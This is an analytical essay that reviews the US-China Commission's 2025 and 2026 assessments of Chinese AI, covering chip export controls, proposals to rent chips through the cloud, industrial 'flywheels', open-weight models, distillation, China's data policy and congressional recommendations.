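These assessments are compatible. Khang was distinguishing how fast each country was moving from where each stood, and Cheung was describing machines rather than AI models. None of the four said that China had overtaken the United States in AI as a whole.

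In her most important testimony, Dohmen told the commissioners that chip controls would probably do little to slow the PLA. The Commission had given this idea one sentence in 2024, and Dohmen now gave three reasons for it. Most weapons run on older, well-tested chips that the rules don't cover. Some military AI, such as software that spots threats in images, needs far less computing power than a language model. And the PLA could mostly get by on a mix of weaker imported chips, Chinese chips and smuggled ones.

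She also thought the controls on chipmaking machines were working better than those on chips, in part because the Netherlands and Japan had joined them. But like the Commission in 2022, she warned that the controls were driving Chinese customers to domestic suppliers, which could spend the extra revenue on research.

Kuiken asked Lin how to think about the Commission's proposed Manhattan Project for AGI when DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had done so much with so little. It was a good question, because cheap progress weakens the case for a huge program and makes a lead harder to keep. Lin replied that DeepSeek's stated mission was AGI and that being first would matter greatly, but he did not say what low costs implied for the program.

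Lin's written testimony gave the Commission something it had lacked in 2024, the names of specific Chinese AGI programs. He said China had at least two "national programs" openly aiming for AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He cited the two institutes' own websites and gave no budgets or deadlines. His evidence shows that the goal had official backing in Beijing, but not that the leadership was running a crash program. He also described DeepSeek as an obscure, moderately funded company with no direct government connection.

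Dohmen added that being first was not the only thing that mattered, citing Jeffrey Ding's work on how technologies spread. She also referred Kuiken to her CSET colleague William Hannas's research on China's other paths to AGI, and mentioned Chinese work on brain-computer interfaces.

### How one industry helps the next

By November the Commission was paying more attention to manufacturing than to chatbots. USCC's *2025 Executive Summary* (2025) lists twelve chapters, none devoted to AI. The main technology chapter, USCC's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), covers electric vehicles, robots and synthetic biology, and does not mention DeepSeek. Several witnesses had encouraged this emphasis. Liza Tobin of the consultancy Garnaut Global, for example, had called manufacturing China's key strategic advantage and thought Washington still underappreciated it.

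The Commission started from the concept of the "industrial commons", which Gary Pisano and Willy Shih of Harvard Business School popularized. This is the stock of suppliers, machines, skilled workers and know-how that any manufacturer in a country can draw on, whichever industry first paid for it. The Commission argued that China's commons had become large enough for progress in one industry to set off progress in others, and it called this effect "interlocking innovation flywheels".

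If a country makes a product in large numbers, the manufacturers' orders let suppliers build bigger plants and lower their prices, while engineers learn by fixing problems on the production line. A second industry that needs similar parts can then start with cheap components and experienced people. It also places its own orders and asks for better parts, which the first industry can buy too.

The Commission's main example starts with phones and ends with humanoid robots. BYD began by making phone batteries, moved on to vehicle batteries, and became China's leading electric carmaker. The phone industry had already paid for much of the early learning about lithium batteries. As BYD and its competitors grew, they needed large numbers of electric motors, cooling systems, cameras and LiDAR units, which measure distance with lasers.

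The Commission listed eight kinds of component that cars and humanoid robots might share, and found Chinese companies using seven of them in both: batteries, cameras, chips, cooling systems, rare earth magnets, actuators (which move a robot's joints) and driver-assistance software. An electric carmaker that wants to build a robot can therefore buy many of the parts from its existing suppliers. Hu Jianya, a researcher at China's industry ministry, forecast that carmakers could cut the cost of a robot to two-thirds of what specialist robot companies were charging.

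Skills and software also carry over from cars to robots. Self-driving cars and factory robots both have to recognize objects and plan a path around them. The carmaker XPeng was designing chips to serve as the "brain" of both. BYD and several autonomous driving companies were developing AI models to control robots. Driving data is probably less useful to a robot than driving software, because traffic records don't show how to handle objects.

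The Commission named ten Chinese carmakers with some connection to humanoid robots, five of which had shown a working prototype. The list was broad enough to include Li Auto, whose chief executive had said only that the company might build robots at some point.

### Is the mechanism real?

There is good evidence that parts and methods move between industries. Suppliers that Apple trained later supplied its Chinese competitors, and the lens maker Sunny Optical moved from phone cameras into navigation for robot vacuum cleaners. One study found that joint ventures with foreign companies raised quality by as much as 12.7 percent in the cars their Chinese partners made independently.

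The evidence for another example is weaker. Tesla worked with the Chinese firm LK Group on a machine that casts a car frame in one piece, and the Commission wrote that LK had reportedly shared the technology with others, including Xiaomi. But one source it cited was a social media post saying that Xiaomi's machines were rumored to come from a different manufacturer. The technique did spread, though perhaps not in the way the Commission described.

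There is also solid evidence that China has deployed industrial robots. It ranked outside the top 20 countries for industrial robots per factory worker in 2015 and third by 2023, behind South Korea and Singapore. It had 1.76 million robots in operation, 41 percent of the world's total. One study found that manufacturers adopting robots became about 10 percent more productive.

The Commission said a lot about how the car industry helps robotics but little about the reverse, so its evidence that the benefits run both ways is weaker. Its clearest example of robots helping carmakers was a Chinese media claim that they would "further enhance the intelligent and technological image of automobile companies", which is a marketing benefit. The diagram behind the idea came from Kyle Chan, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, and the Commission noted that it did not measure how far the industries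 overlap. The Commission also quoted the research firm Rhodium Group, which had written only that China's achievements "arguably" reinforced one another. These passages include no estimate of how much faster an industry grows because a related one is strong.

The link between cars and robots also exists outside China. According to the Commission, Tesla's Optimus robot uses all eight kinds of component. But China has many more companies trying this at once, and a deeper base of suppliers.

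### Waste, overcapacity and weak profits

The Commission presented a fair amount of evidence against Chinese industrial policy. One study of listed companies found that subsidies did little for productivity and tended to go to less productive firms. More than 13,000 chip businesses registered in 2020, and by August 2025 Beijing was struggling to find buyers for the weak ones. Over 100 brands were selling electric and hybrid vehicles in 2024, far more than the market could support. Only about a quarter of the state's guidance funds had raised as much money as planned.

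The RAND economist Gerard DiPippo added that China's high-tech industries, though growing, were too small to offset weakness in the rest of the economy. The Commission called the result a "two-speed economy".

The Commission argued that Xi Jinping wants strong industries more than efficient use of capital, that Beijing will pay for them, and that the companies that survive a price war are usually formidable competitors abroad. It also thought Beijing could afford the spending. One study put Chinese industrial policy at 1.73 percent of GDP in 2019. A later IMF paper put it at 4.4 percent in 2023, with the caveat that this might overestimate subsidies.

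This is a strong answer to anyone who expects waste alone to stop China. The Commission went further and suggested that overcapacity might speed up the flywheels, because carmakers with collapsing profits were looking for something else to build. A Chinese official said the car market was "approaching saturation" and that robots offered room to grow. But a saturated market and falling profits would explain the move into robots without any flywheel. A company may enter a new industry because its old one has stopped making money, and then lose money in the new one too. If both healthy profits and ruinous losses count as evidence that the mechanism is working, it is hard to say what would count against it.

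The best tests are the areas where China had money and a large manufacturing base but still fell short. USCC's *Made in China 2025* (2025), a staff paper published with the annual report, reviews each of the plan's target industries. The Commission referred readers to it and named advanced semiconductors and commercial aviation as the most notable shortfalls. Of the two, semiconductors matter more for AI, since both robots and chatbots need good chips. Cheung had also named torque sensors, which measure a robot's twisting force, among the parts China still bought abroad.

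Industrial robots are another mixed case. Chinese suppliers' share of the home market rose to 47 percent in 2023, after a decade at around 28 percent, but the target the Commission had reported in 2017 was 50 percent by 2020. Kuka, which Midea had bought in 2016, was still the only Chinese-owned company among the world's ten largest industrial robot makers.

I think the flywheel describes well how Chinese companies enter a new hardware business cheaply. Whether it also predicts that they will dominate the next one depends on whether scale and practice are enough for them to make the parts they lack. They were enough for batteries, but so far they have not been enough for the most advanced chips.

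### From factory robots to military machines

In the introduction to its annual report, the USCC grouped AI with quantum computing as "over-the-horizon" technologies that could accelerate China's military and intelligence capabilities. This is a cautious and odd label for AI, since the Commission had described the PLA buying it years earlier.

The technology chapter makes bolder claims. In its recommendations, the Commission called robots and unmanned systems "the physical embodiment of artificial intelligence" and said that China was deploying them at scale across its economy and military, while the United States had not moved beyond pilot programs. The chapter gives good figures for factory robots but none for autonomous systems in the PLA.

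The industrial half of the military argument is more convincing. In a long war, the side that can replace lost drones fastest has a large advantage, and China's factories already dominate the commercial drone market. The Commission therefore asked Congress to have the Pentagon set up a government-owned, contractor-run factory that could switch quickly between making different kinds of drones and unmanned boats.

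The Commission also wanted the president to create a task force on autonomous systems, with a plan due in 180 days. Under its proposals, the Pentagon would test robots for logistics, maintenance and combat. The Commerce Department would investigate whether Chinese companies were dumping robots abroad and would restrict more exports of autonomous technology to China. This program was much broader than the Commission's 2024 recommendation that Congress consider limiting imports of Chinese humanoid robots.

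### Renting chips instead of selling them

The Commission responded to the chip problem by trying to make the controls stricter and easier to enforce. It made five proposals for the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- require technology in advanced chips that reveals when someone has diverted them to China;
- let Chinese customers rent access to certain advanced chips through the cloud, but not buy them;
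- place intelligence analysts inside the Bureau to find out how companies evade the rules;
- replace the "presumption of denial" for some license applications with a "policy of denial";
- pay whistleblowers who report violations.

Under a presumption of denial, officials expect to refuse a license but can still grant one. A policy of denial would give them less discretion to grant one. It would also make the controls harder to trade away, which mattered because, as the Commission observed, Washington's chip bans had become something to negotiate over in trade talks.

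The most original proposal was renting, which would apply to chips that exceeded a performance threshold but that Washington had not banned outright. The Bureau would set the threshold and adjust it as technology improved. Cloud companies would have to check who their customers were and report attempts to get around the rules, or signs that an approved customer was using the chips for military work or espionage.

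The Commission did not explain its reasoning at length, but the appeal of renting chips over selling them is fairly clear. Once a chip is in China, the seller can't get it back or see how it is being used. A cloud company can cut a customer off, and if the chips stay outside China, nobody there can take them apart or pass them to an army laboratory. American companies would still earn money from Chinese customers. In 2023 and 2024 the Commission had treated rented chips as a loophole, but it now wanted renting to be the only legal route and to have it monitored.

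The first of several objections is legal. The Commission proposed a "license exception" for renting, but a license exception only permits something that would otherwise need a license. The Commission had found in 2024 that no general power over cloud access existed. Without that power, an exception would not restrict anyone, so Congress would probably have to create the power first.

Supervision is harder, because a military institute can rent computing power through a company with a harmless-sounding name, and a cloud provider may not be able to tell from the outside what a customer is training. Cutting off a customer doesn't help much once it has downloaded the finished model. The provider would therefore most need to know who the customer is before training begins, when it has the least evidence.

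If rented chips are good and plentiful, they could also help the next DeepSeek train a better model, which the controls were supposed to prevent. If access is unreliable, Chinese companies will have another reason to buy from Huawei, as Dohmen had warned. A Chinese company that relies on servers Washington can switch off is taking an obvious risk, and Beijing has made reducing such dependence its top technology priority.

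I think renting chips is better than selling them, since access can at least be stopped later. Whether renting is better than refusing access altogether depends on the threshold, which the Commission left to the Bureau.

### What became of the AGI proposal

The Commission did not withdraw its call for a national AGI program, but it did not repeat it among the technology chapter's public recommendations, and the term AGI does not appear in the chapter's text. The chapter's first recommendation, on "advanced technology competition" between the two countries, is in a classified annex, so the public can't tell whether it concerns AGI.

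Some commissioners were still interested in AGI. In his prepared statement for the February hearing, Schriver had described competition over "human-like artificial general intelligence" as fierce and said the first country to deploy such technologies would often gain a significant advantage.

In public, the Commission made much the same argument about quantum computing. It asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 and warned that being first could have irreversible consequences. It said it "presumes" that China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Kuiken had made a similar assumption about Chinese AI in May. The quantum proposal was more specific than the AGI one, with a deadline, three fields in which to seek an advantage, and a list of laboratories and training programs to fund.

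## 2026: open-weight models, data and the whole AI supply chain

Most Chinese AI laboratories let anyone download their models. *Two Loops*, a USCC paper by Commission staff analyst Ngor Luong published on 23 March 2026, argued that this was helping China both by spreading its models among developers and by putting them to work in its factories. Luong had testified to the Commission about Chinese AI investment in 2024, when she worked at CSET.

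Her conclusions come from a staff paper, which doesn't have the standing of an annual report that the commissioners have voted on. The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* nevertheless presents them as the Commission's own.

### How the loops are supposed to work

The first loop starts when a company releases a model's weights. Other developers download them and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task they want it to do. Many then upload the result, known as a derivative. Chinese laboratories can build on each other's versions, so their next models have a better starting point and attract more developers.

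The second loop is in the physical economy. For example, a factory installs a model to inspect parts on a production line. Cameras record thousands of good and bad parts, and the factory trains the model on those recordings. The improved model can then take on more of the work, which produces more recordings.

Small models connect the loops. A factory camera doesn't need a general-purpose model, and a cheap model that has learned one task may do the job better. Luong cited Nvidia researchers who thought small models could handle most of the routine work in AI systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. Their position paper is more an argument about where the industry is going than a measurement of current use.

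Luong uses "digital loop" in two senses, and the difference matters for policy. In most of the paper it means the spreading and reworking of open models, but in her key findings it also includes training frontier models, because she writes that US export controls target the loop by restricting the chips used for that training. A developer may need thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model but only a few to adapt an existing one. The controls therefore affect the start of the digital loop, where laboratories make new base models, and have little effect on the rest.

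### Downloads and visits

The best evidence for the first loop comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Total downloads of Chinese models there overtook those of American models in August 2025. In November and December, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese, and developers were uploading derivatives of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate of American ones. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives by the end of the year.

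The most popular model in those weeks was a small one that captions videos. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had made it by fine-tuning a Qwen model, which was fifth on the list. This illustrates Luong's point that one Chinese company can avoid most of the cost of training by starting from another's work.

Chinese models had also spread in the United States, though nobody knew exactly how far. Luong passed on a rough estimate by a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that 80 percent of American startups build on Chinese base models. This was one investor's impression rather than a survey result, and the figure would be surprisingly high if it covered all startups, including those that only pay to use a closed American model. In November the House Homeland Security Committee also found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much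 of this use was hard to track.

The results are different when one counts people using AI products. Luong took most of the figures below from AICPB, a Chinese ranking firm, and the last row from Microsoft.

| What Luong compared | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Open models released by 2025 (Epoch AI's count) | 337 | 622 |
| Visits to the leading chatbot, December 2025 | 451 million | 5.7 billion |
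| Visits to the leading coding assistant, December 2025 | 1.85 million | 304 million |
| Visits to the leading AI agent, December 2025 | 189 million | 13.5 million |
| Rate of AI adoption, second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 28.3% |

The RAND Corporation had similarly found that American models received 93 percent of worldwide visits to language model websites in August 2025. Website visits don't count people who use AI through a phone app or inside another program, and Luong cautioned that Microsoft had weaker coverage of China. Even so, the American lead in chatbots is too large for these problems to explain. Luong concluded that China's success with open models had not clearly led to market share in applications, where much of the money is.

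### Near the frontier with fewer chips

Luong's boldest claim is that openness lets Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier "despite significant compute constraints". She had strong evidence of the constraints. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's major cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was $98 billion. America's xAI used about 33 times as many calculations to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for its largest model, Qwen3-Max.

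Luong also had decent evidence that the Chinese and American models were close in performance. On an index of test results by the firm Artificial Analysis, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 in January 2026. Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Luong judged that the best closed American models were still slightly ahead of Chinese open ones by most measures.

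The price difference is weaker evidence of efficiency than it seems, because a low price may only mean that someone else is covering the cost. Luong explains that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software and that Beijing subsidizes the use of models that are already cheap.

Some of the efficiency was real. DeepSeek had popularized large open models with a "mixture of experts" design, which saves computation by activating only the most relevant parts of the model for each piece of text. But Luong also argued that the American strategy of training ever larger models was hitting diminishing returns. This reduces the value of chips less than she suggests, because reasoning models also need plenty of computing power, both to train them to reason and to generate the reasoning for each answer.

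Distillation is a second explanation for how Chinese models got so close. A developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models. According to the USCC's glossary, Anthropic and OpenAI claim that Chinese laboratories have distilled their models on a large scale, through fraudulent accounts and intermediaries. In April the Commission noted that this effectively gets around the chip controls, because the Chinese laboratory benefits from computing that the American company paid for.

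Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the laboratories they accuse, but the House committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese entities were using increasingly sophisticated methods to extract them. If distillation explains a large part of the progress, openness explains less of it, and Chinese laboratories would find it harder to overtake the models they learn from.

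*Two Loops* has a few technical slips like those critics found in the 2024 report. Luong writes "ChatGPT-5" for OpenAI's GPT-5. Her table of Chinese models lists DeepSeek's R1 as built on Qwen and Llama, which is true only of the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1. Her training data comparison pairs an Nvidia model that learned from video with an Alibaba language model, though a footnote warns that the Nvidia figure is an outlier. These slips don't change her argument, but the training data comparison is almost no help in judging which country has more useful text.

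### A self-reinforcing advantage, or just wide use?

Either loop works as Luong describes only if each cycle makes the next one bigger and China keeps most of the gain. Her evidence covers the first half of each loop much better than the second.

Downloads clearly lead to derivatives, but it's less clear that derivatives lead to better base models. When a company in Ohio runs Qwen on its own computers, Alibaba learns nothing from it unless that company chooses to publish something. With a closed model, every question passes through the developer's servers. In this respect OpenAI, with billions of visits a month, has a better feedback loop than Alibaba.

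China also can't keep the gains from openness to itself. Luong reports that mixture of experts and step-by-step reasoning are now standard in frontier models, including American ones. That is evidence of Chinese influence on the field, but an improvement doesn't widen anyone's lead if every competitor adopts it.

The history of Meta's Llama is the strongest reason for doubt. Llama was the leading American family of open models, and developers built many derivatives of it. If popularity strongly reinforced itself, Llama should have been hard to displace, but Chinese models overtook it. By late 2025 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, partly because it feared that Chinese laboratories had used Llama to catch up. A better or cheaper American open model could presumably overtake Qwen as Qwen overtook Llama. OpenAI and Nvidia had both released new open-weight models by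 March 2026, but the House committee complained that the United States had none that could compete at the price and performance customers wanted.

Luong's main example of the second loop is a factory in Guangdong where AI trained on camera footage improved quality inspection. The factory cut its equipment repair rate by 20 percent and saved more than 1 million renminbi ($140,000) a year. The example doesn't show that the footage improved anyone else's model, and pictures of one company's parts may not help much in inspecting another's.

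Luong gives reasons why such data might not be shared. Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data between companies. Tang Jie, a cofounder of the model developer Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's good data was "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. For the loop to strengthen Chinese AI as a whole, somebody has to persuade the owners to share their data, collect it from thousands of factories and put it into a common form.

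Robotics is the most plausible case. Lessons about gripping and balance could carry over from one robot to another. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Fourier have published training data, though American robot makers can use it too.

Luong also overstates her case when she says that advanced semiconductors do not constrain the loop. An inspection model can run on modest hardware, but the factory made it by fine-tuning a base model that took many advanced chips to train. If Chinese laboratories stopped producing new base models, factories could keep improving the old ones for years, though probably with diminishing gains.

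The evidence shows that developers use Chinese models very widely and that Chinese companies save money by reusing each other's work. It does not yet show a compounding advantage, which would require showing that models with access to Chinese deployment data improve faster than comparable models without it. The 2025 report, on which Luong built, also lacked this evidence for its "flywheels."

### Data as an entry in the accounts

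*The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a USCC staff issue brief of 18 August, focuses on data itself. It reports that Beijing formally designated data as a factor of production in 2020, placing it alongside land, labor, capital and technology in the Communist Party's economic thinking. The designation also committed the government to managing how companies create, value, trade and use data.

A set of twenty policy measures followed in 2022. The next year the Finance Ministry issued accounting standards that let companies record qualifying data as an asset. Luong described them as the first national standards of their kind.

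Suppose a machine-tool maker spends 10 million renminbi collecting and labeling records of how its machines wear out. If it has to treat this as an ordinary expense, its profit for the year falls by the full amount. If it can record the data as an intangible asset, it can spread the cost over several years and show a lender that it owns something valuable. A company that gathers data to sell can record it as inventory. Recording data in either way gives managers a new reason to find out what data they hold and to look after it.

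However, accounting rules can't make the data useful. A company may put a high value on records that no AI developer wants, and a bank that lends against them may lose money. Companies were already avoiding China's official data exchanges in 2024, but Beijing has kept building institutions. The November bulletin listed on USCC's *Research* page reports that a state-owned National Data Group has been inaugurated, which could mean that Beijing is determined to build a data market or that the market was not growing by itself.

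The staff also wrote that Beijing was gathering data to improve its intelligence collection and armed forces as well as its economy. This argument is broader than the one about population that witnesses criticized in 2019, but the witnesses' main objection, that the value of data depends on its use, still applies.

### Stolen data and missed meetings

The Commission had taken testimony on data at a 30 April hearing called "Taking a Bigger Byte: China's Expanding Strategy for Data Dominance". The schedule in NTD's *US–China Economic and Security Review Commission Holds Hearing on Beijing's Data Strategy* (2026) lists Commissioners Leland Miller and Chris Slevin as co-chairs. Witnesses on the first panel, which covered why China acquires data, included Andrew Lohn, Nigel Cory of Crowell Global Advisors, and Joseph Lin, chief executive of a company called Twenty.

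Lin (2026) thought that people often misunderstood what made Chinese hackers sophisticated. The hackers move quickly and on a large scale, hide behind other people's hijacked routers, and use software flaws that are already public. They don't always need flaws that nobody else has found. They also "live off the land", using legitimate tools already on a victim's network so that little looks out of place. Lin based this on the public record of three Chinese campaigns that American officials call Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon.

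This is useful evidence about how China takes data, and it suggests that ordinary maintenance of old equipment would prevent a fair amount of this theft. It is not evidence about AI, because stolen telephone records can help an intelligence service follow an official without improving any AI model.

On their visit to China in 2026, commissioners did not get many of the meetings they wanted with leading technology firms, where they could have learned more about the use of data. One explanation is that Beijing sees the Commission as a participant in American policymaking rather than a research body. A Chinese executive who explained the company's data strategy to the commissioners could reasonably expect it to appear in a recommendation to Congress.

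### The AI stack, layer by layer

The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has two chapters on technology. Chapter 7, "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", is about data. Chapter 8, "Silicon to Sovereignty", is about China's attempt to control the AI stack "from Wafer to Weights". Its title ends in "Part One", so the Commission presumably plans a follow-up.

Each layer of the stack depends on the one below. Machines print circuits on silicon wafers, the wafers become chips, data centers full of chips train models, and companies build applications on the models. An assessor who works through the layers in order is less likely to repeat the Commission's mistake of 2017, when it declared China "on par" in AI largely because Baidu was good at speech. The table combines the Commission's 2026 findings with figures from its glossary and from *Two Loops*.

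| Layer | China's position |
|---|---|
| Chip design software | Two American companies and Germany's Siemens hold 85 percent of the market |
| Chipmaking machines | China trails; the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines |
| Memory | China trails at the top end |
| AI chips | Huawei's Ascend and Cambricon's Siyuan trail Nvidia and AMD |
| Software for programming the chips | China has no equal to Nvidia's CUDA |
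| Models | Chinese models are slightly behind the best closed American ones and lead in open-model downloads |
| Applications | American products lead in most categories |
| Industrial data | China has the biggest manufacturing base, but its data is scattered |

China's stronger positions are in models and industrial data (the last rows of the table). Its weakness in chips is partly due to the physical difficulty of making them. According to the glossary, a standard wafer can hold thousands of small chips for ordinary electronics but fewer than 80 the size of Nvidia's H100, so a handful of defects can ruin a large share of the larger chips. Chinese factories can make advanced chips on older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes more time and money.

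Accounts differ on how centrally China's AI development is planned. *How China Builds AI Power*, an account of a panel held by the Institute for Security and Technology, starts from the premise that firms, localities and laboratories compete with each other and that nobody plans the system from the center. Luong, by contrast, had called Beijing's approach "state-directed". Both may be right about different layers of the AI supply chain. Beijing has spent heavily on chip factories for over a decade, while DeepSeek became famous without any direct government connection known to the Commission's witnesses.

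The stack is also an incomplete picture because its upper and lower layers depend on each other. If Luong is right about factories, data flows down from applications to models, so a country with strong applications could slowly fix weaknesses in the layers below. Rhodium Group calls the narrow American focus on today's strengths "AI stack myopia".

Every layer of the AI supply chain needs money, and in chapter 10 the Commission described Hong Kong as an important channel for mainland technology companies to raise foreign capital. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), mainland-controlled companies accounted for 96 percent of the city's initial public offerings in the first half of 2026. The Shanghai model developer MiniMax listed there in January, raising $619 million, and its share price doubled on the first day. Luong took this as a sign that investors believed in open models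 as a business, but a successful share sale doesn't settle whether a company that gives away its main product will make a profit.

### The military's search for Nvidia chips

The Commission wrote that China was trying to evade export controls to get advanced semiconductors for its military's "intelligentization" drive, as AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) reported. The Commission also found that Chinese-made AI chips still trailed those of Nvidia and AMD.

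The Taiwanese press article *算力缺口「相當大」！美國會年度報告* (吳, 2026) described procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which units linked to the PLA repeatedly sought Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under American sanctions, had recently bought H200 chips and rented computing power.

The requests do not show whether any chips arrived, or how many, so the university's purchase is stronger evidence than a long list of requests. The count could also be too low, because the records are public and a unit that expected trouble over an American chip might leave the brand out of its notice.

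The list of uses helps explain why the PLA goes to such trouble to get Nvidia's best chips. Hanna Dohmen had told the Commission in 2025 that chip controls would do little to slow the PLA, because most weapons run on older chips. But simulating a nuclear explosion or training a large model takes far more calculations than guiding a missile. The controls could therefore hinder military research while leaving most existing weapons unaffected. The public evidence does not include the figures needed to estimate how much they hinder it.

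### Using a chip without owning it

The Commission also found that Chinese companies had been using Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, and the Commerce Department announced a new rule that same week to stop this (Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*).

A Chinese laboratory can use the chips remotely. A company in Malaysia, for example, can buy them, put them in a data center and rent out time on them. The laboratory then sends its training data and software over the internet, trains its model there and downloads the weights. The chips never enter China, so a rule about shipping them there does not apply. The Commission had been describing this gap since 2023.

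The rule addresses this by regulating chips according to who will use them as well as where they are going. The law firm Morrison Foerster said in November 2026 that the rule took effect on the 19th and requires a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement applies to the supply of chips to the data center, which Washington already knew how to regulate.

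Much depends on how "significant" is defined. A laboratory might rent smaller amounts of computing power from several providers, or go through a company registered in Singapore whose Chinese owners are hard to identify. Splitting up the work would hamper training, because training a large model works best on many chips in one place with fast connections between them. Evasion should therefore be easier for running models than for training them.

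The new rule fits awkwardly with the Commission's 2025 advice, which was to have Chinese customers rent certain advanced chips instead of buying them. The Commission wanted to allow this under a license exception, but there was no general license requirement for the exception to apply to. The new rule partly supplies that requirement. However, it treats renting as suspect, whereas the Commission had hoped to make renting the normal, supervised way for China to get access.

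There is some evidence that losing access would hurt. *The Business Times* reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost overseas Nvidia chips entirely. Moonshot makes Kimi, one of Luong's main examples of a Chinese model that achieves more with fewer resources. The company had an interest in making the rule sound harmful, but also in not worrying its investors. If the report is right, some of the progress that seemed to have been made without advanced chips relied on advanced chips in other countries.

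### If the controls work, how does China keep advancing?

In November the Commission wrote that the gap in compute was "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls". In March its analyst had written that China was innovating close to the frontier anyway and building an advantage the controls might not prevent. Both statements can be true, because the first is about how much computing power China has and the second is about what it achieves. But if the controls reduce China's supply of chips without holding back its AI very much, the shortage alone doesn't make them a success.

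The 2026 evidence suggests at least three explanations for how Chinese laboratories stayed close, and each calls for a different response.

- They may have learned to use chips more efficiently. Tighter chip controls would then do less good than in the past, though efficiency also helps American companies, which have more chips to be efficient with.
- They may have had more computing power than it seemed, through smuggling and foreign data centers. In that case enforcement matters a great deal, and the remote-access rule could widen the gap between American and Chinese models.
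- They may have distilled American models. The remedy would be for American companies to detect and block the accounts that do it, and a rule about chips would help only indirectly.

All three are probably true to some extent. The Moonshot report supports the second and suggests that the controls had not yet been fairly tested, though their defenders had said the same after DeepSeek's success.

It is also hard to say how much of the compute gap comes from the controls. On Luong's main figures, American cloud companies were outspending Chinese ones by almost nine to one in 2025. The controls may explain part of this, because Chinese companies can't spend money on chips they aren't allowed to buy. But she also noted that data centers in the regions of China offering cheap power were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. A country short of chips in general would not leave that many idle.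 More likely, China has too few good chips in the right places, at least partly because of poor planning.

China could also still get some advanced American chips in 2026, despite the controls. The News reported that Washington had approved exports of Nvidia's second most advanced chip in December 2025. According to Stan, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China in the third quarter of 2026, before its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them. A Reuters review also found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary published after the report, puts the value of restricted chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. These figures measure different things and shouldn't be added together,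 but they are large enough that China's progress in 2026 can't count as progress without American chips.

The annual report and *Two Loops* still differ on how much a lead of a year or two matters. The annual report, with its emphasis on chips, leans toward the view that chips decide who builds the most capable models and that those models then speed up everything else. On that view, even a short lead is valuable and the controls are worth a lot of trouble. *Two Loops* leans toward the view that most of the gains come from putting decent models into factories and offices, so a country can fall behind at the frontier and still do very well.

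### What the Commission asked for in 2026

The report contains 30 recommendations, two more than in 2025, and ten of them are key. Radio Free Asia summarized the recommendations on AI, chips and data.

The Commission wanted independent security reviews and time-limited permission for the use of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security and work with sensitive personal data, but it did not propose a general ban. It also wanted companies to disclose more about where their models come from.

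This division is sensible, because a Chinese model that suggests recipes is a much smaller risk than one that helps run a power grid. Time limits also suit a technology that changes every few months. The review itself is the hard part. Luong had cited a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones, which shows that tests can find some problems. But the House committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, so a model could pass the review and still contain a hidden flaw.

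Disclosure may be more useful than review, because a hospital can't ask for a review of a Chinese model if it doesn't know that its software supplier uses one. After several rounds of fine-tuning, the supplier may not know either. According to AsiaOne, the Trump administration was already considering a rule requiring American companies to publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Two days after the Commission's report, the two House chairmen went further and recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as Smalley reported.

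The Commission asked Congress to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that anyone exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not take manufacturing or AI capacity that the United States needed. The certificate would cover advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory closely so that data can move between them very fast.

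Earlier controls aimed to limit what China could do with a chip, while this proposal aims to protect the supply for American customers. Factories can make only so many of these parts, so each memory stack that goes to a Chinese data center leaves one fewer for American data centers. The proposal would allow some sales to continue. Its weakness is that an exporter can hardly know who would otherwise have bought the parts. Without a clear test of what the United States "needs", officials could use the certificate to block all sales or allow them all.

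The data proposals come in two parts. A "U.S. Data Initiative" would coordinate how the federal government manages its data and recognizes it as an asset, and set up an opt-in system for the use of personal data. Luong had complained in March that the United States had no equivalent to China's effort to turn industrial deployment into a data asset. The initiative borrows a little of the Chinese approach, but she was writing about factories, and federal records cannot replace the data that machines produce on a production line.

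The other part would require data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, to get consumers' consent before selling or sharing it. Even with consent, they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. This ban is reasonable, because a person who clicks "agree" can't judge what a foreign intelligence service might do with millions of such records. It would close a legal route by which China can buy Americans' data, but it would not have stopped any of the hackers Lin described.

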